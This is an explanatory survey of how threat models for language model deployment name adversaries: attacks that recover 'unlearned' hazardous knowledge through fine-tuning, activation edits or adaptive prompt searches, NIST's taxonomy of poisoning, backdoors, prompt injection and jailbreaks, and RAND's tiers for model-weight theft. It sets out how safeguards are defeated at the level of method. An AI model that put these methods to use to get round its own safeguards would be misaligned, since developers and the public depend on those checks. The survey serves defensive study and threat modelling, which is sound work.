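# Threat-model taxonomies for language model deployment: naming the adversary so that defences can be matched to it

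## What a threat model for a language model specifies

A threat model specifies who may attack a system, what they want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, and developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) need to do the same. A developer may want to keep a model from explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous, reciting a stranger's medical record, or following a command that somebody hid in a web page. Available defences stop some attackers but not others. Taxonomies of threat models therefore sort attackers into adversary classes, groups that share a level of access, knowledge and resources, so that a deployer can name the classes a defence has to withstand.

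### One model, three attackers

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge. Whether it has worked depends heavily on who is trying to extract that knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, that had been treated with RMU, an unlearning method meant to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly and the unlearned one 29.9%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

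Suppose three people want the missing knowledge. One of them types questions into a chat window and can recover little or none of it.

Another adversary is a customer of a company that hosts the model and lets customers fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on ten examples of material that the developers had meant it to keep, such as general biology, and the score rose back to 61.6%. Ten harmless examples cannot teach a model the contents of WMDP-Bio, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. They had direct access to the weights, but Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a hosted fine-tuning interface may allow the same kind of attack. The danger is not limited to small models. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) removed core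 safeguards from GPT-4 through its fine-tuning interface with as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones.

The last person has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can watch and alter its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it reads. Łucki and colleagues found directions in those activations that accounted for most of the unlearning's effect, and cancelled them while the model ran. Without any change to its weights, the model scored 64.7%, slightly higher than before the unlearning.

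The claim that a model has forgotten something is roughly true for a person using it through a chat window, but false for a person who has downloaded the same model. Even for the chat user, the claim needs qualification. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) allows its attacker only plain questions in varied formats, with no specially crafted prompts, and reports that unlearning methods struggle even then.

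### The parts of a threat model

Authors disagree about how much a threat model must specify. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) say in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* that it should state the risks under test and the actions and information available to the adversary. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, also want it to state the adversary's goal and the benchmark, because a small difference in the rules, such as how much of the prompt the attacker may alter, can produce a large difference in the results. A threat model that specifies the adversary's goal, access, knowledge, attack budget and adaptivity covers most of what either group wants.

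The goal is what the attacker wants. The three people above all want hazardous knowledge, but the attacker in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) wants to discover which questions a developer made the model forget. If the deleted material was private information about a named person, the list of questions is itself revealing, and an unlearning method that blocks every answer might still leak the list.

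Access is what the attacker can do to the system: send it queries, fine-tune it, edit its weights. Some attackers never use the model themselves. They plant text in a document that it will read on behalf of someone else, an ability that NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists as "resource control".

An attacker can have a lot of knowledge and little access, or the reverse, but the two are easy to confuse because they often occur together. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies classifiers rather than language models, distinguishes two attackers who both hold the complete model, only one of whom also has its original training data. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives its attacker the unlearned weights and a little of the deleted data, but not the model from before unlearning. This restriction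 matters because an attacker with both versions can compare them to find out what the unlearning changed.

A user with only chat access may have read the developer's paper on how the unlearning works. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats unlearning as a security measure, would move that user up a class for this knowledge alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts such information in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

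An attack budget is the number of queries, or the time, money, data or computation, that the attacker may spend. The research organisation RAND ranks attackers by resources in five tiers, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. The budget alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), researchers removed a deceptive habit from the reasoning model QwQ and hardened it against relearning attacks, in which further training restores what unlearning had hidden. After an attack with ten training pairs, the model was deceptive on about 4% of the test items, but with 25 pairs it was deceptive on over 83%. The claim that this model resists relearning would therefore be true only at the smaller budget, and any attacker could easily obtain fifteen more pairs.

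Adaptivity is whether the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. GCG, an automated search for strings of text that defeat a model's safeguards, had failed against RMU in earlier evaluations. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to how RMU works and found a text prefix that raised the score on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 53.9%. The search requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can send text to the same model could reuse the prefix.

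Schwinn and colleagues give an example where the attacker changed even less. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues published a defence with a certified guarantee. A second model inspects every substring of the input, and the system refuses if any of them looks like a harmful request. The guarantee covers attackers who leave a recognisably harmful request in the text. Schwinn and colleagues got a harmful answer with an attack that contained no such request. NIST describes the same pattern across a decade of work on image classifiers, where researchers tested defences against weak adversaries and stronger attacks later broke them.

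### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Most of the literature reduces access to three levels. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to any weight or input would change the output), and includes the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access covers everything in between, where a person can send queries and also has partial knowledge of the system or partial access to it.

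Authors mostly agree on the two ends of the scale but divide the middle differently, partly because Casper and colleagues define the levels by what a person can access, whereas NIST defines them by what the attacker knows. Even authors who consider the same interface can classify it differently. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) and *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) both study attackers who receive the model's word probabilities and cannot see its weights, but the two papers use different names for these attackers.

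| What the attacker has | How authors class it |
|---|---|
| Queries that also return word probabilities | Black-box in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*; grey-box in *Pandora's White-Box* and for Casper and colleagues |
| Queries, plus the knowledge that the developer applied unlearning | Grey-box for Shankar and colleagues; black-box with outside-the-box information for Casper and colleagues |
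| A hosted fine-tuning interface | Grey-box for Pelrine and colleagues; beyond ordinary grey-box for Casper and colleagues |
| The weights, without the training data | Grey-box for NIST; white-box in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* |

*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that tell whether a given record was in the training data, splits the grey-box class in two for fine-tuned models. Its "practical" grey-box attacker knows something about the base model and can imitate the fine-tuning through a public interface. The "full" grey-box attacker also has some of the fine-tuning data and knows the techniques used. This distinction helps, but a claim such as "robust to grey-box attackers" still means very little until its author lists what the attacker knows and has access to. NIST groups fine-tuning interfaces with downloadable weights under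 one capability, "model control", and the two can be equivalent for a relearning attack. However, a host can inspect the examples a customer uploads and close the account, but has no such control over someone who has a copy of the weights.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

The formal target is much stricter than a low score on a test. Let D be the training data and D_f the forget set, the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove. The rest, D \ D_f, is the retain set. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model as it stands. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the data, the forget set and the existing model and returns a new model. Shankar and colleagues write the target as

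U(D, D_f, A(D)) ≈ A(D \ D_f)

The right-hand side is the model the developer would have got by training from the start without the forget set. Retraining a very large model for every deletion is impractical, so U approximates that model without full retraining, and ≈ stands for how close the approximation has to be.

Training involves chance, which makes each side a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. A common relaxation, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, requires that for every set T of possible models

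Pr[U(D, D_f, A(D)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ D_f) ∈ T] + δ

Here ε and δ are small tolerances, and setting both to zero recovers the exact version. No set of models may be much more likely to result from unlearning than from retraining without the forget set. Meeting this standard also defends against an adversary who has downloaded the weights, because the unlearned model's weights then contain almost nothing about the forget set that a retrained model's would not.

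Researchers often apply the word "unlearning" to much less. *Position* (2026), a paper about overuse of the term, argues that a change in a model's outputs can be useful without being unlearning, which it says requires a precisely specified forget set and a comparison with the retrained model. Shankar and colleagues found no method in the families they reviewed that meets the strict standard. They grade methods by depth, from behavioural suppression through representation-level attenuation to true forgetting.

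The definition also fits poorly when the worry is weapons, because it is about data and a deployer who fears misuse cares about a capability. A model retrained without D_f might still work out a dangerous answer from documents that nobody thought to put in D_f. Łucki and colleagues use a more practical criterion for this case, under which unlearning has failed if any method recovers significant accuracy either without updating the weights or by updating them on data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

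### Other defences, and two ways to choose badly

A deployer can also use other defences. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Input and output classifiers are separate models that screen what users send and what the model returns. Training-data filtering removes dangerous or private material before training begins. Access restriction limits who may use the model and how much of it they can reach. How well each of these works also depends on the attacker. For instance, a classifier that runs on the host's servers cannot screen what someone sends to a copy of the model they downloaded and run at home.

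Calibration means choosing and testing a defence at the strength that the named adversary class requires. One mistake is to choose a defence too weak for its attacker. RMU's designers assumed black-box access, which no longer holds if a deployer publishes the model's weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that several well-known unlearning methods, tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all failed to prevent a relearning attack. That attack trained on about a thousand questions from the hazardous subject itself, so some of the recovery may have been new learning; the ten harmless examples are clearer evidence that unlearning had not removed the knowledge. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that held up well against four types of black-box attack but did worse once the attacker could fine-tune on the forgotten data. Such a method may still be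 good enough for a hosted model with no fine-tuning interface.

The opposite mistake is a defence so strong that it costs usefulness and buys nothing. Shankar and colleagues write the trade-off as a choice of model parameters θ that minimises

L_r(θ) − λ · L_f(θ)

where L_r and L_f are the model's errors on the retain set and the forget set, and λ sets how hard the developer pushes towards forgetting. A larger λ usually means more forgetting and a worse model. Łucki and colleagues' results put rough prices on this. Besides RMU they tested NPO, a method that trains the model away from chosen answers. On ordinary questions about dangerous biology the two were level, at 29.9% and 29.5%. Under the attack on activations NPO did far better, with 45.1% against 64.7%. But on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the NPO model scored 52.1% and the RMU model 57.1%. If the only attacker is someone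 typing ordinary questions, the deployer who picks NPO gives up five points of general ability for a resistance that this attacker never tests. (That is one small model and one way of tuning NPO, so the exact price should not be taken too seriously.)

An unlearning method can damage a model's general ability and still be partly reversed by an attacker. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the material it is meant to forget (the forget set). On Zephyr-7B, this reduced accuracy on general questions to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. A relearning attack then raised general accuracy to 54.5% and accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 points.

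## NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems

A deployer writing a threat model needs words for what attackers do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the US government's vocabulary for this. NIST published the report in March 2025 under the number AI 100-2 E2025. It has six authors, who work at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

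NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data, such as reconstructing part of a model by sending it carefully chosen queries. Attacks on the surrounding platform, such as breaking into a server and copying a model's weights, are left to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. They treat predictive AI, such as spam filters and face recognition, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Many attacks work on both types, but a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide commands in material the model was only supposed to read. The supply chain also differs, because one company often trains a generative model,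 another adapts it and a third builds a product on it, which gives attackers more places to interfere.

### Objectives, capabilities and knowledge

In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to stop other people from using the system, for instance by planting text that makes a chatbot do a long, pointless task before it answers. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that serves the attacker. Researchers have done this to a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and have used web pages to change how chatbots summarised a source. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the model, its training data or the documents it can read.

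Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth objective for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the model's outputs. A jailbreak is the usual example. They do not subdivide this category by what the attacker wants help with, because the same techniques tend to work whatever the restriction is for. This is sensible for cataloguing techniques, but it groups a teenager who wants a rude poem with someone who wants to culture a pathogen, and a deployer would presumably spend far more on stopping the second.

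For generative AI the taxonomy has four capabilities:

- **Training data control:** the attacker can insert or change some of the examples a model learns from.
- **Query access:** the attacker can send inputs and read the outputs. Some services also return word probabilities or let users adjust how the model picks its words, which gives an attacker more to work with.
- **Resource control:** the attacker can change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is running.
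- **Model control:** the attacker can change the model's parameters, through downloaded weights or a public fine-tuning interface.

The list for predictive AI has six entries. It includes control of the source code and of the inputs the model sees after training, and it separates attackers who can choose the labels on poisoned examples from those who cannot. (If antivirus software labels the files in a malware collection, for example, an attacker can submit a file but cannot decide what the label will be.)

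An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box, as the previous section described. Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptivity as part of white-box knowledge, because their definition of a white-box attacker includes knowing which mitigations are in place. The scale therefore has no good place for a chat user who has read about the defence, so a deployer would do better to record such knowledge separately.

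### Two attacks in every dimension

Extracting training data and poisoning it both concern the same data, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| Dimension | Extracting training data | Poisoning training data |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Generative; predictive models face the related attacks of data reconstruction and membership inference | Predictive and generative |
| Life-cycle stage | Deployment | Training, including fine-tuning and learning from human feedback |
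| Objective | Privacy compromise | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise or misuse enablement |
| Capability | Query access; model control makes the attack stronger | Training data control; to use a backdoor, the attacker must also get a trigger into the model's input |
| Knowledge | Black-box is enough | Black-box, grey-box and white-box versions exist |

Researchers first demonstrated extraction on generative language models by planting canaries (artificial, easily recognised text) in the training data and getting the model to reproduce them. Later work extracted text from GPT-2 without canaries, by prompting the model with many different openings and using membership inference to judge which outputs came from its training data. Others recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence to continue. Larger models are generally more likely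 to reproduce training text exactly.

Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction works better when the attacker already has more specific and complete information. In the newspaper example, the attacker used a sentence from the article and needed no knowledge of the model's architecture or training. Their knowledge scale mostly measures what an attacker knows about the machine learning system, so it barely distinguishes a stranger from a former colleague who already knows much of someone's medical history. For a deployer worried about personal data, what the attacker already knows about the person could matter more than whether the attacker can see word probabilities.

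Poisoning attacks can have several purposes. Early attackers made spam filters useless by sending junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, which taught the filters to treat ordinary mail as spam. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. An attacker who poisons the human feedback used to train a language model can create a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak.

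Poisoning a dataset need not cost much. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and leave others to download the contents. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers also release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of each file, so that anyone downloading the data can detect a substitution. Hashes don't help if the files were already poisoned when the hashes were made.

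Poisoning has also happened outside laboratories. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down within a day, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter. Other attackers caused misclassifications at VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to identify malware, by submitting near-copies of one ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. Outsiders cannot poison a model this way after release if its developer trains it once and then freezes it, although its original training data may still contain poison.

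### Attackers without a ranking

The taxonomy classifies attacks by their goals and the access they require, but it does not rank attackers by their resources. Vassilev and colleagues mention resources only in passing. They warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get past query limits, but do not specify the resources needed. They also caution that evaluations may miss vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

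The taxonomy's own examples show that the knowledge scale should not be used as a substitute ranking of attackers, with black-box attackers at the bottom. In one case study, a commercial detector of phishing pages passed 4,600 uncertain samples to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal disguise. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of these attackers needed to know anything about the model's internals. White-box analysis is still useful as a worst-case test, but it gives little idea of which attackers a system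 is likely to face.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation about how much risk an organisation should accept, because they think this depends too much on the particular use. They also explicitly leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use a system given the evidence on attacks and mitigations. They list mitigations for each group of attacks but never say which one is sufficient against which attacker, though different chapters contain some partial answers.

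| Mitigation | Where it helps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unusual examples from training data | Poisoners who control a fairly large share of the data | Stealthier poisoning |
| Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input | Small changes to an input, with a mathematical guarantee | Changes larger than the guarantee covers |
| Limiting queries and flagging suspicious ones | Some attempts to copy a model through its interface | Motivated attackers with ample resources |
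| Separate models that screen inputs and outputs | Extra assurance alongside other defences | Attacks on the screening model, which may also fail on the same inputs as the main model |
| Unlearning | Reducing the harm that a misused model can do | Attacks that recover supposedly unlearned data |

These entries are too coarse for calibration. For example, the entry on unlearning does not distinguish a chat user from someone who has the model's weights, although the RMU results in the previous section differed enormously between the two.

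### What the mitigations can guarantee

Cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, so developers mostly adopt mitigations because they seem to work. But attacks described in one paper bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and attacks in another defeated thirteen published defences.

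Differential privacy is the main exception. It is a way of training a model, or releasing statistics, so that including or leaving out any one record makes little difference to the result. Suppose an attacker examines a model and guesses whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. If the developer trained it with privacy parameters ε and δ, then

Pr[attacker says "in" | record was in] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attacker says "in" | record was out] + δ

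This has the same form as the relaxed definition of unlearning in the previous section, and it holds however much time or computing power the attacker has. If δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, an attacker who wrongly says "in" for 1% of absent records can correctly identify at most about 1.1% of the records that were present, which is hardly better than guessing.

However, a small ε usually makes the model less accurate, and organisations often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so for the same attacker the right-hand side is far above 100% and the inequality rules out nothing. The actual protection may be much stronger, because the bound describes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also test privacy directly, for instance by planting canaries and trying to detect them.

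The guarantee also covers only certain attacks. Differential privacy protects individual records against membership inference and reconstruction, but it does not stop an attacker from copying the model, and several papers found that it failed to hide general properties of the training set, such as the proportion of people with a sensitive attribute. A claim that a model is "differentially private" is therefore incomplete unless it gives a value of ε and names the attack.

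Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They also cite a result that no model-based detector can block every impermissible output.

These results are less bleak for a deployer than they sound. They establish that a successful prompt exists, but a person with only an evening to spare may never find it. Vassilev and colleagues similarly defend testing before release because it can make an attack harder than a would-be attacker is willing or able to manage. Calibrating defences in this way requires an estimate of how much effort the attacker will make.

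NIST lists unlearning among the measures for a developer who assumes that some attackers will get past the model's refusals. It is meant to leave the model with less that is worth extracting. Filtering the training data has the same purpose, but NIST warns that it may harm the model's ability to generalise and to recognise harmful content. For requests to delete personal data, NIST notes that exact unlearning gives stronger privacy than approximate methods but takes more computation. It does not say when approximate methods are enough.

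### ATLAS, OWASP and Cisco

Security teams also use other catalogues, which classify different things. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, is organised by attacker technique and illustrates techniques with case studies. It is only partly a record of attacks seen in use, though people often describe it as one. It includes the VirusTotal poisoning, but also cases that Vassilev and colleagues identify as researchers' demonstrations, such as a universal bypass of the malware detector made by the security company Cylance. A deployer who finds a technique in ATLAS should therefore check whether a criminal has ever used it.

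OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten common risks in applications built on language models. Each entry is a weakness in the application, such as excessive agency, which means that a developer has given a model more permissions or autonomy than its job requires. That weakness exists whether or not anyone is attacking, so the list is a convenient checklist for developers but less useful for deciding whom to defend against.

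Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, published in 2025, claims to bring these approaches together. It groups techniques by the objectives they serve and covers harmful content as well as security breaches.

If someone hides text in a web page, and an assistant that reads the page forwards its user's private email to a stranger, NIST would classify the attack as an indirect prompt injection, carried out through resource control to compromise privacy. ATLAS treats the same event as an example of a technique, OWASP treats it as exposing a weakness in the application, and Cisco's framework files the technique under an objective. None of these labels indicates what kind of attacker wrote the hidden text, such as a student or an intelligence service.

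### Formal standards at the end of 2026

In November 2026, NIST's official page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues still carried the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy, with a note that a future update would correct one error. The report is voluntary guidance, so it does not legally require anyone to name an adversary.

NIST is also turning the taxonomy into more practical guidance. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to write overlays for AI. It was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST renamed it under an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to cover language model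 assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers.

In an outline for the predictive overlay, NIST (2026) proposed labelling each control with the taxonomy's identifiers for the attacks it addresses. This would link attacks to defences more systematically than the taxonomy does. NIST assumed that the organisation already applies its controls for moderate-impact systems, and the proposed format does not include the attacker's strength. One of the listed controls covers threat modelling by developers, but NIST marked it only for additional explanation, with no change to the requirement.

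NIST had planned to issue the first drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. In October the January outline was still the latest overlay document on the project page, and NIST planned to finish the series in 2027. Even with the finished overlays, deployers would have to choose which suggestions to use, since NIST invites organisations to adopt as many or as few as apply to them.

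The international standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, is further along and was published on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Its stated aim is to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate these threats by providing information, so it does not require a deployer to name an adversary either. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the security firm IsecT (2026), the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, membership inference and prompt injection. IsecT finds that the standard largely assumes motivated and capable attackers and contains little about insiders. IsecT also notes that it covers threats to the owner of an AI system but not to people whom someone else might harm by misusing the system. A deployer worried about biological weapons would therefore find less in it than in NIST's category of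 misuse enablement.

ETSI, a European standards body, comes closest to imposing an obligation. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including threat modelling that addresses attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. An organisation that claims to comply must therefore analyse attacks, but it could do so without stating who the attacker is or how much they can spend. The standard binds only organisations that adopt it or are required to follow it by contract or law.

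## RAND's five levels of attacker for stolen model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) ranks attackers in five levels by their resources. It estimates what each level could do to steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and lists the defences a developer would need against each. NIST's taxonomy does not rank attackers by resources, and it leaves weight theft to ordinary cybersecurity.

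A developer can't control what a thief does with stolen weights, and the thief needs little else to run the model. The thief also avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. To run the copy, the thief needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). But weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets. They take up terabytes, so a theft is easier to notice, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture. Most employees can also use a model without being able to read the whole file of weights.

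RAND leaves out people who misuse a model through its normal interface. It also leaves out models whose developers have published the weights, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

### Five tiers of operational capacity

RAND defines each level by the largest operation it includes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

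| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Equipment and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access to the target; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
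| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

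The levels describe operations rather than organisations. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, and a skilled hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random. A developer therefore has to estimate the resources an attacker would commit to stealing a particular model, which may be far less than the attacker has.

### From attack vectors to chances of success

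RAND next listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts knew from operations that never became public. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security.

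With their help, RAND scored how likely each tier was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with ordinary security. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if it is only one step in the theft. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

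One vector is finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which partly explains the scores.

- **OC1 scores 1.** A budget of $1,000 cannot buy a zero-day, and an amateur is unlikely to find one in a few days.
- **OC2 scores 2.** The whole budget would buy only the cheapest, though a capable person might find one in several weeks.
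- **OC3 scores 4.** Ten professionals with $1 million can buy some flaws and spend months looking for others.
- **OC4 scores 5.** A hundred specialists with a state behind them will usually have what they need.
- **OC5 also scores 5,** since the scale goes no higher.

Market prices are a poor guide for OC4 and OC5. RAND points out that states develop such capabilities once and use them many times, so each further operation costs them much less than the price of a zero-day suggests. The two tiers differ on a separate vector, direct access to zero-days at scale, where OC1 through OC5 score 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5.

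### Five security levels

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker tier with the same number. It first assigned each defence against a vector to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector, so defences against individual zero-days begin at SL2. RAND then adjusted the results with its experts, partly so that a system would still hold if one defence failed.

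| Level | What the system should achieve | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to stop amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely to stop most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely to stop criminal syndicates or insiders | Interfaces that make weights harder to copy, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
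| SL4 | Likely to stop most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The higher levels give weaker assurance that the defences will hold. In mid-2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

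RAND's taxonomy is the clearest example of matching defences to a named adversary. A company that wants to withstand criminal syndicates can look up which attacks they could carry out, which measures it needs and which it doesn't. Eight attack vectors score 1 for the three lowest tiers and more than 1 for OC4, including armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which can recover secrets from signals that equipment leaks. A company that aims for SL3 can reasonably skip defences against these eight.

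RAND warns that extra spending on software security does not make up for weak physical security, and that an attacker can still steal the weights of an otherwise well-protected system if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

### How reliable the estimates are

The scores look more precise than they are. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments rather than numbers. RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average. It overruled experts whose claims contradicted the evidence, for instance if they called an attack infeasible for a tier that had already carried it out.

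Experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and the three lower tiers of attacker. They disagreed much more about spies, supply chains, physical intrusion, and what OC4 and OC5 can do. For AI-specific attacks, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. They broadly agreed on the defences at SL1 and SL2, but not on those at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

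The method also doesn't include building a system to a given level and attacking it. The unlearning results in the first section came from experiments, so other researchers can repeat them with a larger attack budget. RAND's claim that SL3 would probably stop ten professionals with $1 million rests on judgement. That may be the best available, since states don't publish their operations, but RAND itself gives several reasons to think it has underestimated the threat. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

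A score of 1 can also mislead, because RAND treats such attacks as likely infeasible although the score allows a chance of up to 20%. It applies to a single operation, too. If each attempt has a chance p of success and n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, since the same patch may stop all twenty, but there are many amateurs. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, although its scores do not include this.

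The estimates are also becoming outdated. Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a talk given that May, that somebody had just used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. RAND measures attackers in people, time and money. If a model can do some of a skilled researcher's work, a person with $1,000 and a few days is more dangerous than RAND's definition of OC1 implies, and the score of 1 for zero-days is probably already too low.

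### Insiders on a single ladder

RAND ranks all attackers on one scale, where each level has all the capacities of the levels below it. It acknowledges that this is a simplification, since attackers differ in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and access. Insiders are hard to rank this way. A senior researcher with a grudge may be a worse hacker than an OC2 professional, yet already has access that a syndicate would spend months trying to obtain. RAND places this researcher in OC3 with the syndicates because robust defences against either require a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly.

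For each attack vector, RAND scored whichever member of the OC3 tier would be best at it. The OC3 scores may therefore not describe any real attacker, since they can combine an employee's access with a syndicate's hacking skills. SL3 likewise includes defences against both, so a company that adopts it but fears only outside criminals would pay for some defences against its own staff. The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

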